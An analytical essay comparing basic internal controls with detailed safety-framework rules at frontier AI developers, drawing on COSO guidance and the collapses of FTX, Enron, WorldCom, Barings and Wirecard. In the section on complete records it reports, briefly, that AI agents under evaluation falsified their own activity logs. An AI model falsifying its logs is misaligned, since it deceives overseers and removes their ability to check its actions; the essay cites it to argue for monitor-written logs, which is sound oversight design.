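# Basic Internal Controls and Detailed Rules in the Governance of Frontier AI Developers

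## What are basic internal controls, and how do they differ from detailed rules?

Internal controls are procedures an organisation uses to prevent or detect error, theft and unauthorised action. Most are routine, such as requiring two signatures on a large cheque, counting stock once a year, and showing the accounts to directors who do not work for the chief executive. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, need these controls too. They also work under a growing number of detailed rules, which specify in advance, often with thresholds, what a company must do in a particular situation.

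Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published examples of both. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a detailed rule, a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For those models, the company plans to maintain or improve a package of protections called ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced the package with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it included a basic internal control of a kind long familiar in banking, "two-party authorization for model weight access". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Two-party authorisation prevents any employee from getting access to the weights alone. To apply the threshold, somebody has to measure what a model can do and decide how much help is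 significant, whereas the two-person requirement works the same way whatever the model can do.

Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards each capability level requires. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to such frameworks, so the thinking behind the frameworks now influences law. Investigators of collapsed companies such as Enron and FTX found that basic controls were missing. The worry is that AI governance is developing elaborate thresholds while lacking the same kind of controls.

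### The COSO framework

The standard American model of internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which first published it in 1992. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) calls it the predominant framework in practice. COSO defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, management and other staff carry out, "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in operations, reporting and compliance. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no system gives certainty. COSO stresses that the process consists of what people do at every level of the organisation, not just policy manuals and forms.

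COSO divides the process into five components, with seventeen principles beneath them:

- The control environment is the set of standards and structures on which everything else rests. It includes a board that is independent of management and oversees the controls.
- Risk assessment is the work of finding out what could go wrong, and COSO names fraud as something every organisation must consider.
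- Control activities are the actions themselves, such as approvals, locks and checks, including those over technology.
- Information and communication covers getting reliable information to the people who need it, inside the organisation and outside.
- Monitoring means testing whether the components work in practice and reporting the defects, with serious ones going to senior management and the board.

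Two-party authorisation belongs to control activities, the component most people think of when they hear "control", but the other four components matter as much. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which adapts COSO for public agencies, treats a system as effective only if all five components work and work together. A developer with excellent locks could still fail that test if nobody told the board that staff had been propping the door open.

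COSO intends the framework for organisations in any industry, and bank supervisors came to a similar view. Their international body, the Basel Committee, had typically issued guidance on controls over particular activities, such as derivatives trading, but its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) covers everything a bank does. A basic control, in this sense, is one that almost any organisation needs, whatever its business.

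### Preventive and detective controls

Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens. For example, a payment system may hold a transfer until a second person approves it. A detective control finds the event afterwards, such as when someone checking the monthly bank statement sees a transfer that nobody approved. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, mainly because they are usually more cost-effective, and notes that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem.

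Detecting theft quickly matters more for model weights than for cash, because a bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent transfer but a developer cannot recall a copied file. One of the more than 100 security controls in Anthropic's ASL-3 package combines prevention and detection by limiting the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to move them out, and the unusual traffic would give the security team a chance to block the transfer. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to finish before anyone noticed.

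### Eight basic controls

GAO lists sixteen common categories of control activity, several of them specific to government programmes. We derived eight essentials from this list by leaving out the government-specific categories, merging those that overlap, and adding the board, internal audit and reporting lines from elsewhere in the COSO scheme. Another author might divide them differently.

1. Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can authorise an action, carry it out and record it. In a payments office, one person approves the invoice, another sends the money and a third enters it in the ledger. The researcher who wants a copy of the weights should likewise not be the person who grants the request or keeps the access log.

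2. Limited access to valuable assets. Only a few treasury staff hold credentials for the company's bank account, and they lose them on the day they change jobs. In the security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, and anyone who did need access would get it temporarily, with the fewest permissions that would do.

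3. Approval of exceptional actions. A payment above a set limit, or to a supplier nobody has used before, needs a director's signature. Releasing a model before its tests are finished is exceptional in the same way, and so is moving weights to a new data centre. Each calls for written approval from a named senior person.

4. Reconciliation against an independent source. The company compares its own ledger with the bank's statement, which its staff cannot edit. GAO's version for physical assets is to count them periodically and compare the count with the records. A developer can compare its list of approved copies of the weights with what a scan of its storage turns up, provided that the people who keep the list do not also run the scan.

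5. Complete records. Every payment has an invoice, an approval and a date, kept where an auditor can find them. For a model release the equivalents are the test results, the decision, and any objections that staff raised. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add a requirement for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own: the system that watches an agent should write the log, never the agent. They cite agents under evaluation at OpenAI that falsified their own activity logs.

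6. An informed and independent board. Directors who owe nothing to the chief executive see the accounts and can refuse a large purchase. Directors of a developer would need to see the safety results before a release, and to have the power to delay it.

7. Internal audit is a team inside a company that tests its controls and reports to the board rather than to management. It might pull forty payments at random and look for the approval behind each. At a developer it could take a month of requests for access to the weights and find out whether the second person read them or simply clicked "approve".

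8. A route for bad news to reach the top. A clerk who suspects her manager of inventing suppliers needs someone other than the manager to tell. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, offers at least one recipient outside the reporting line of the officer who runs the policy, and promises the board quarterly updates on the reports.

Small organisations cannot always divide every task among several people. GAO accepts this and asks managers to design an alternative control. In a ten-person firm, for example, the owner might review every payment after it is made. AI companies could fairly have claimed this exception when they were young, but the leading ones are now far too large.

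All eight controls are vulnerable to management override, in which senior people set aside a control that binds everyone else. For example, a finance director might tell a clerk to make a payment and find the paperwork later, or a chief executive might release a model while its safety review is still open. GAO regards segregation of duties as a partial defence because an override then needs accomplices, but it accepts that people can collude. COSO counts both override and collusion among the limits of any internal control system. It also warns that a company with a poor process for choosing directors may end up with a board that cannot oversee the controls properly. The board, internal audit and the reporting route belong on a list of basic controls, alongside locks and ledgers, because they let information bypass the chief executive.

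### Where rules and controls overlap

Rules and controls overlap. GAO's *An Introduction to Internal Control* describes internal control as a system of "rules, processes, and specific procedures". A rule can also require a control, as when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. But either can exist without the other. A shopkeeper may open the bank statements herself out of habit, with no rule requiring it, and a policy may require a test at a certain threshold even though nobody independent checks that the test took place.

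In practice, detailed rules require more advance knowledge than basic controls do. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A capability rule is only as good as the developer's choice of those evaluations. Basic controls mostly avoid this problem because they require only that a company know what its valuable assets and serious decisions are. But they don't show what a model can do. Having two honest employees approve every access request, for example, won't reveal whether the model can help someone build a weapon. To find that out, a developer needs a test and some agreement on which results should worry it.

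Sometimes a basic control is written into a detailed rule and so applies only once the rule's trigger is met. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include internal restrictions or monitoring that would stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the company's usage policy. This standard defence against management override appears among the measures for AI that can automate research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. The placement is odd for such an elementary control, since a bank would not wait for a comparable milestone before applying its payment limits to the chief executive. Anthropic's executives do face other checks in the meantime, because its reporting channels, internal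 reviews and roughly annual third-party check on procedure apply at every capability level.

### Strong and weak forms of the claim

The complaint that AI governance neglects the basics can mean two different things. The weaker claim is that basic controls get too little attention, for whatever reason. The stronger claim is that elaborate rules displace basic controls, because money, staff time and political effort go into thresholds, and the controls end up worse than they would have been under simpler rules. Gaps in the controls would be enough to establish the weaker claim. The stronger claim also requires evidence that the rules caused the gaps, such as controls that deteriorated as the rules multiplied, and this evidence is much harder to find.

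The ASL-3 case is only one example, but it suggests that displacement did not occur there. The threshold system gave Anthropic an occasion to announce tighter control over its weights, before it had determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the protections. But Anthropic also described two-party authorisation as a practice taken from other security-conscious organisations, and wrote in 2024 that many of the planned measures were already in place, so it might well have adopted the control without a threshold.

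### Who has compared AI companies with failed or regulated firms

Amy Winecoff, a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes the fullest comparison with Enron in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (2024). She blames the energy company's fall on both individual fraud and a culture that prized risk-taking, and says AI companies invest far less in managing risk than in innovation. Enron professed "respect" and "integrity" in its 1998 annual report, but staff who questioned the accounting met indifference or retaliation. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000 for what Winecoff calls largely ceremonial audits, and she warns that AI companies could buy similar "audit washing". She adds that Enron's board approved obvious conflicts of interest, that risk teams at AI companies often lack the authority to change anything, and that hiring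 from one ideological circle leads to groupthink.

Winecoff's essay covers several of the eight controls, namely the board, the audit and a channel for reporting bad news. It omits segregation of duties and reconciliation because it is mostly about culture. It gives specifics about Enron but only generalities about AI companies. Winecoff's remedy for empty principles is to spell out what they require of each team, so the essay does not easily support the view that detail is the problem.

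Other authors start from the practices of ordinary regulated firms. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal audit could find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, says AI risk practices seem to be evolving "in a vacuum" and recommends giving each risk a single owner, as finance does. It concedes that AI risks change unusually fast and that much of the harm would fall on society rather than on the company.

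The most direct support for the weak form comes from Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They find that developers commission outside tests of particular models and hold security certificates, but see little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the safety frameworks. They also judge that audits of governance would cost less, cause less friction and go out of date more slowly than audits of models. If they are right, governance gets less scrutiny than models even though auditing it would cost less. But those ratings are judgements, and companies publish so little that some checks may take place without any public evidence of them.

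Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to audit frontier AI developers, because other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". The audits would cover security practices and internal decisions as well as models. They worry that auditing could itself become box-ticking. The highest level of audit they describe could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think that level and the one below it are not yet feasible.

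Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the most varied cases: Enron, the Boeing 737 MAX and Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had broad powers but never used the strongest. They want a named person responsible for every consequential decision and an outside supervisor who can stop a defined set of actions. They also come closest to the strong form of the claim, arguing that the policy debate stalls because people try to settle many details before taking a first step. When they coded fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the second signature, they found that almost all had begun as a single rule at a single point. This is suggestive, but the list covers only safeguards that caught on, so it cannot show how many simple beginnings failed. Their argument is also about delay in public debate, and it does not show that detailed rules weaken the controls inside a company.

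## What did investigators find inside companies that collapsed?

After a large company collapses, an outsider usually examines its records. At FTX, the new chief executive did this. Enron and WorldCom each set up a committee of directors, and the British government asked the Board of Banking Supervision, a body linked to the Bank of England, to investigate Barings. Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG eight months before the company failed, to test allegations in the press. All of these investigators wanted to know where money had gone, or whether it existed, so they had to work out who could move it, who checked, and what anyone had written down.

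### FTX (2022)

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges when it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Customers deposited money and crypto assets with the exchange to trade there. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of a trading firm called Alameda Research, and the exchange let Alameda borrow customers' funds. FTX normally closed a borrower's positions automatically when losses reduced the collateral too far, but Alameda had a secret exemption from parts of that procedure. Alameda traded with the borrowed money, which exposed customers to its losses. The FTX group also spent about $5 billion on businesses and investments in late 2021 and 2022 (its venture holdings included a stake in Anthropic), and it lent or paid more than $1 billion to insiders. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in early November, the exchange could not pay them.

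Most of this comes from John Ray, a restructuring specialist who had worked on the Enron bankruptcy and replaced Bankman-Fried on the day of the first filings. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), Ray told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" in a career of more than forty years. He had been in the job for six days, so many of his findings were provisional, but he gave Congress much the same account a month later in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022).

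The worst gap was probably in custody. A private key is the secret code that lets its holder move a crypto asset. FTX stored some keys to hundreds of millions of dollars without encryption or effective security. It used an unsecured group email account as the "root user", the login with full powers over a computer system, which gave access to private keys and other sensitive data for FTX companies around the world. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang controlled access to the main businesses' digital assets, and nothing in the systems stopped senior managers from redirecting customers' deposits.

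FTX also failed to check its records each day against the blockchain, the shared ledger on which crypto transfers appear. It could have looked up much of what it held there, while most companies have to ask a bank for an independent record. On the day of the bankruptcy filing, someone moved at least $372 million of crypto out of the group without authorisation. By 17 November, when Ray signed his declaration, his team had secured about $740 million of crypto but could not tell which of the group's businesses it belonged to.

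The group had no accurate list of its bank accounts or of the people who could sign for them, so Ray could give the court only an approximate cash total of $564 million. The bankrupt companies had no accounting department and paid outsiders to do the work. Their balance sheets left out what the exchanges owed customers for deposited crypto, which was probably their largest debt. Ray could not compile a complete list of who worked there.

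Many of the group's companies, especially those in Antigua and the Bahamas, apparently never held a board meeting. Employees asked for payments in an online chat, and whichever supervisors happened to respond approved them with personalised emojis. The group used company money to buy homes in the Bahamas for staff and advisers, some of whom put the property in their own names with no paperwork showing the money was a loan. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages after a short time, and he encouraged employees to do the same. Ray called the lack of lasting records of decisions one of the most pervasive failures at the exchange, and wrote that his own team was keeping written records.

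Ray's 45-page first interim report on control failures, published in April 2023, found that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements. Bookkeepers had left some 80,000 transactions in catch-all accounts labelled "Ask My Accountant". Alameda "often had difficulty understanding what its positions were", according to a passage of the report quoted by The Block. Ray blamed "hubris, incompetence, and greed", according to Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure*. Because of the incompetence, even honest managers would have had trouble telling whether customers' money was safe.

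FTX did have a few controls. Two accounting firms gave opinions on the 2021 accounts of its American and international exchanges, although Ray advised the court not to rely on those accounts. FTX also had a real safeguard in automatically closing losing positions, but it exempted Alameda, the borrower that mattered most, which is a clear case of management override. LedgerX, a derivatives business supervised by a US federal regulator, was in much better shape than the rest of the group. Ray believed that it was solvent, and it held $303 million of the $564 million in cash that he could find, most of it restricted. The founders, Bankman-Fried and Wang, did not control the digital assets of LedgerX or some other licensed subsidiaries. This counts in favour of detailed regulation, since the rest of the group lacked that separation between the founders and the assets.

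According to the interim report, the president of FTX US complained about the lack of a proper management structure, and the company then cut his bonus and told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried. It also dismissed a lawyer who had raised concerns about Alameda's controls. Ray believed, however, that many employees and some senior executives did not know about the shortfall. The public learned of the trouble in November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge who sentenced him put customers' losses at $8 billion. The bankruptcy estate eventually recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the filing.

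### Enron (2001)

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had set up and managed private partnerships called LJM1 and LJM2 that did business with Enron, so he had an interest on both sides of each deal. Powers (2002), a law school dean who joined Enron's board to lead its investigation, counted more than twenty of these deals between June 1999 and June 2001.

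In the last two quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the partnerships. The sales took the stakes off its books before the accounts closed. Enron then bought back five of the seven, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seems to have lost value.

Other deals resembled insurance. Enron owned investments that might fall in price, and entities called the Raptors contracted to cover the losses. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended mostly on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. An accounting rule about outside ownership let Enron treat the entities as independent. The arrangement worked while Enron's share price stayed up, but when the shares and the investments fell together, the Raptors owed more than they could pay.

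Enron's board knew about the conflict of interest from the start. It allowed Fastow to run the partnerships on condition that the chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve each transaction and the board's audit committee review the deals once a year. In October 2000, Fastow told the finance committee that Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, was also reviewing and approving them. If carried out, these reviews would have given the deals more scrutiny than most corporate deals get.

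The design still had flaws. Some of the people who negotiated for Enron reported to Fastow, so they were bargaining against their own boss. A company that permits a conflict of interest on the understanding that the profits will be modest needs to ask about those profits, but Enron's board did not learn how much Fastow was making from the partnerships until October 2001.

The partnership reviews that did exist were done badly. The chief accounting officer told Powers that he saw his role mainly as checking that the right business staff had signed off, which left unclear who was checking that the price was fair. Skilling appears to have had almost no involvement, and his signature was missing from many of the approval sheets. The audit committee's annual reviews were short and shallow. Salon (2002) quoted Powers as listing "inadequately designed controls, poor implementation, inattentive oversight"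 among the causes, and all three apply to these reviews.

Powers found that managers had kept important information from the directors, but he also blamed the directors for not asking for more. Later in 2002, U.S. Senate investigators were harder on the directors, concluding that the board had approved the partnerships "with few questions asked" and had seen plenty of evidence that Enron's accounting was risky. Giving a board better information can fix the problem if managers deceived it, but won't help much if the directors already had the information and stayed passive.

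Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, was also a weak check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Powers concluded that Andersen had failed in its duty to tell the board of its concerns about controls over the partnership deals. An internal Andersen email from February 2001 suggests that the firm was worried about how Enron described the partnerships to investors. A week later, an Andersen partner assured the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure.

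Several people inside Enron noticed the problem. The treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained to Skilling in March 2000 that his staff were in an impossible position when they negotiated with Fastow's partnerships, and he soon moved to another job. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Lay passed the matter to Enron's regular law firm, which had advised on some of the deals. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Newspapers reported on the partnerships in October, and Enron lost its credit within weeks.

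Powers calculated that the Raptors and related deals had raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. He let two colleagues invest in one deal, and each turned about $6,000 into $1 million.

### WorldCom (2002)

WorldCom, a telephone company based in Mississippi, committed a larger fraud with much simpler methods. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, call the fraud "relatively mundane". The three, who joined the board after the scandal broke, found that the finance staff made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and early 2002.

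Most of the entries reduced line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other networks to carry calls, which were its biggest expense. A company sets aside money in its accounts for bills it expects. If a bill turns out smaller, the company can release the difference, which increases its profit. WorldCom released about $3.3 billion this way in 1999 and 2000, in some cases without any apparent analysis of whether the money was still needed. By the end of 2000, little was left to release. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, then had staff move $3.5 billion of line costs from expenses to assets, a treatment meant for purchases such as equipment that will be used for years. In the second quarter of 2001, this turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million.

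WorldCom staff adjusted revenue in a similar way. For many quarters, they compared actual revenue with the target after the quarter had closed and looked for entries to fill the gap. The committee found handwritten calculations of the gap. It identified $958 million in revenue that WorldCom had recorded improperly, and its accounting advisers questioned another $1.1 billion.

The most important missing control was a rule that nobody could enter a large sum in the books without evidence. WorldCom's general accounting group regularly recorded tens or hundreds of millions of dollars based on a conversation or an email from a senior person, including entries of exactly $334,000,000 in July 2000 and exactly $560,000,000 a year later. Many of the staff, some of them qualified accountants, told the committee they thought their job was just to enter numbers. Investigators found some of the supporting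 records spilling out of boxes in a storage room, and others did not exist.

WorldCom divided the work between departments, which should have made the fraud difficult. General accounting in Mississippi made the entries that turned expenses into assets. A separate group in Texas kept the company's property register and had to alter it by hand, because the new "assets" had never gone through the normal approval process for capital spending. Another group was responsible for that approval. Sullivan therefore needed many people to go along with him, and most of them did. Segregation of duties assumes that the second person can refuse, but refusing at WorldCom took unusual courage. Staff were afraid of losing some of the best-paid jobs in Mississippi. When a senior employee at UUNET, the company's internet business, refused to reduce line costs without support for the change, the controller, David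 Myers, threatened to fly to Washington and make the entry himself.

Other controls were just as weak in practice. Written policy told employees to report unethical instructions to their manager, human resources or the legal department. The committee learned of only two complaints to human resources about accounting ethics. Neither led to action, and both employees left soon afterwards. The board's audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. The board seemed to satisfy many of the governance checklists of its day, yet it approved more than $400 million in loans and guarantees for the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, so that he could pay his personal debts without selling WorldCom shares.

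Arthur Andersen audited WorldCom as well. It planned its work around the company's controls instead of testing large numbers of transactions, but did not test the controls enough to know whether it could rely on them. WorldCom repeatedly refused to let Andersen see the computerised general ledger, the central record of all entries. Andersen did not tell the audit committee about these refusals, or that it had privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. In 2000 WorldCom's British staff told Andersen's UK team that American managers had ordered them to release $33.6 million that the staff thought the business needed. The team told its American colleagues, who apparently accepted senior management's explanation.

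Internal audit finally exposed the fraud, though it was poorly placed to do so. The department reported in most respects to Sullivan and until 2002 generally stayed out of financial reporting. One senior manager had never heard of the department. In 1999 its head, Cynthia Cooper, asked for a monthly revenue report, and Sullivan told a subordinate not to give her "the total picture". In July 2001, after its auditors had begun to look at line costs, Myers had them blocked from the part of the accounting system that showed adjustments from headquarters.

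In the spring of 2002 Cooper's department began an audit of capital spending, where Sullivan had hidden the line costs. Sullivan and Myers tried to discourage the audit, but the auditors persisted and found the entries in the general ledger. When they asked Myers to justify the entries, he admitted that he had no justification. The audit committee took the matter seriously once it heard. The board gave Sullivan a chance to defend the accounting, then dismissed him. WorldCom announced on 25 June 2002 that it had misclassified $3.852 billion. The improper entries ultimately totaled $9.25 billion, and the company wrote about $80 billion off the book value of its assets.

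Cooper's team discovered the false entries three years after the first ones were made and within two months of Ebbers's resignation, so the discovery does not prove that internal audit works. Nobody can say whether the team would have succeeded while he was still in charge. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers. They had clear evidence that Ebbers knew of some of the tricks with revenue, but only Sullivan's word that Ebbers knew about the line costs. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

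### Barings (1995)

Senior managers at Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, were among those deceived by one of their own traders. Nick Leeson joined the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He made large unauthorised bets and hid the losses in an account for trading errors. His managers believed that he was exploiting small price differences between exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling its equivalent on another, which involves very little risk. Exchanges demand cash from traders whose positions lose money, so Leeson asked Barings in London for funds, and it sent them.

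When Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, published the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), he told Parliament that the bank's hidden loss had grown from more than £20 million at the end of 1993 to more than £200 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Roughly three-quarters of the loss therefore came in the final weeks.

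Leeson could hide so much because he made trades in Singapore and also ran the back office there, the department that processes the paperwork for trades, so he controlled the records of his own trading. A back office run by someone else will notice when a trader's reports don't match the exchange's records. Segregation of duties is the standard defence against this, and Barings had none in that office.

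Barings' London office had a second chance to catch the fraud because it supplied the money. Nobody there independently checked Leeson's requests for funds or tried to match them to trading positions. The inquiry concluded that anyone who examined the supporting information would have found it meaningless. Managers generally thought the money was being lent to clients. If so, Barings had lent more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and the bank's credit committee never formally considered the lending. In all, Barings advanced £760 million, according to confidential documents obtained by The Independent. Managers also failed to ask how a supposedly riskless business was making such extraordinary profits. Throughout 1994, no one at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities.

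Barings' internal auditors found the central weakness and recommended in August 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office. The bank did not act. Senior managers met about Singapore repeatedly from October onwards, also without result, while Leeson avoided executives who wanted explanations. If Barings had promptly separated trading from the back office, the loss might have stayed below the £200 million it had reached by December 1994, which would still have been a disaster but less than a quarter of the final sum. Unlike WorldCom's internal auditors, who had to fight for information, the auditors in Singapore had what they needed.

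External checks did no better. The Singapore office of the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation. A precise numerical limit proved as easy to set aside as an auditor's recommendation. British banks had to notify the Bank of England before risking more than 25% of their capital on a single exposure. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule, then took almost two years to restore the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether the concession had contributed to the collapse.

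The inquiry blamed Leeson's trading and "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind", as quoted in Insterp's *Corporate Governance scandals*. It saw no need to change the basic framework of British regulation, only to apply it better. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, thought this complacent and wanted the government to consider a new banking commission. Clarke replied that the same people would do the regulating under a different name. Brown became Chancellor two years later and moved banking supervision out of the Bank of England.

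The board conducting the inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he declined to cooperate and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore.

### Wirecard (2020)

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the DAX, the country's main share index. Part of its business was referring online merchants to outside partners, which processed the card payments and owed Wirecard most of the fees. According to Wirecard's own figures, the subsidiaries that dealt with three of these partners earned most of the group's operating profit from 2016 to 2018. Most of the money the partners owed never reached Wirecard's own accounts. It supposedly went into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security in case the partners suffered losses. Much of Wirecard's apparent success therefore consisted of a balance that an outside trustee said he held.

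KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how this balance got into the accounts. Every quarter the trustee sent a letter that gave a total for each Wirecard company but listed no individual payments. Wirecard then adjusted its ledger to the new total with a single entry. KPMG found no discrepancies between the letters and the ledger, but this did not verify the balance, because the ledger entries came from the letters. Proper reconciliation required statements from the bank that held the money, and KPMG could not get any for about €1 billion of payments. It could verify only €85 million, which the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

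KPMG tried to get better evidence but largely failed. The trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered inquiries. A law firm took over and reportedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG received electronic copies of statements that showed opening deposits of €1,000 and then larger transfers in December 2019, but the statements did not mention Wirecard. An employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG staff in person that the money belonged to Wirecard. Scanned confirmations dated March 2020 repeated this for both banks. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the departments that handle such inquiries but did not get it during the pandemic, and it declined to vouch for the scans.

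Several basic controls were missing at Wirecard. The company said nobody took minutes at its management board meetings. KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had checked whether either trustee was reliable. The board resolution appointing the second trustee was dated February 2020, about three months after the handover. There was no evidence that a second person had checked the currency conversions, and KPMG received no written instructions for the control work in this business. Some contracts arrived unsigned or months late. Where payments differed from the contracts, Wirecard said the contracts were only "framework agreements" and the parties had changed the terms without writing anything down.

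Wirecard held quarterly meetings with the partners, at which staff compared transaction volumes and reportedly tolerated differences of up to 5%. The records of these meetings were partly screenshots. Wirecard first told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for 2016 and 2017, but on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, Wirecard's auditor, EY, supplied minutes for those years. KPMG noted that it had not checked the authenticity of anything that had arrived in the last few days, though it did not accuse anyone of inventing the minutes.

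KPMG also ran a much more sophisticated test, comparing more than 200 million transaction records that Wirecard supplied for December 2019 with the partners' statements. The totals agreed to within 0.017%. KPMG warned that it had not yet traced the transactions to actual payments or asked the merchants about them. The warning was justified, because agreement between two sets of records is weak evidence that there is money behind either.

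The people who noticed the problems at Wirecard were outside the formal system or had gone around it. Whistleblowers took documents to the *Financial Times*, which published articles about the company's accounts from January 2019. KPMG learned that Wirecard's internal whistleblowing channel had received nothing relevant during the investigation. KPMG could not determine whether the partner revenues existed. Markus Braun, the chief executive, presented this as good news, telling reporters that "the allegations were not confirmed", as Busvine wrote for Reuters. According to a later review by ESMA, the European securities regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

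### Missing controls and controls on paper

FTX and Enron needed different kinds of scrutiny. At FTX, a few simple requests would have revealed a lot. An investor who asked for a list of bank accounts, the minutes of the last board meeting and the name of the person who approved payments would have received either nothing or something alarming. The international exchange company had about 600 outside investors and the American one about 570. No investor apart from the co-founders held more than 2% of any part of the group, so perhaps none felt responsible for asking or had the power to insist on an answer.

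Enron would have looked careful if it had received the same requests, because it could have produced minutes in which the board discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, a list of the officers who had to approve each deal, and a form with spaces for their signatures. To discover the problem, an investigator would have had to read the forms for individual deals, notice that Skilling had not signed many of them, and ask the people who had signed what they had checked. Auditors call this a test of operating effectiveness. It tests whether people carried out a control in practice over a period, rather than whether the control is well designed on paper.

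Enron's weak controls may have been more dangerous than an open admission that it had none. The Powers Report found that the directors understood Fastow's conflict of interest and accepted it because they believed the reviews would keep the deals fair. Without that reassurance, they might have told him to choose between the partnerships and his job.

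## Which basic controls failed most often?

Five famous collapses, those of FTX, Enron, WorldCom, Barings and Wirecard, are too few to show which weaknesses are common. Fraud examiners, bank supervisors and accounting researchers have each studied larger numbers of cases, and their answers differ because they looked at different kinds of wrongdoing.

### Fraud by insiders

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) asked them about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone defrauded their own employer. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, covering 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Nine in ten cases involved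 theft or misuse of the employer's assets, while only 6% involved false financial statements, the offence at Enron and WorldCom.

ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness that contributed to each fraud. Of the examiners, 33% named a lack of internal controls, 19% an override of existing controls, and 18% a lack of management review. Another 7% named poor tone at the top, 7% a lack of competent people in oversight roles, and 4% a lack of independent checks or audits. The largest category is also the vaguest. "Lack of internal controls" could mean a shared password or a payment system that didn't require a second signature, so the survey gives only a rough idea of which controls were missing.

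Fewer than 1% of the examiners blamed the lack of a way to report problems, but a reporting route still belongs on a list of basic controls. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. ACFE asked what had allowed the fraud to happen, and a hotline does little to stop someone from starting one, so the answers probably understate the value of any control that works mainly by detection.

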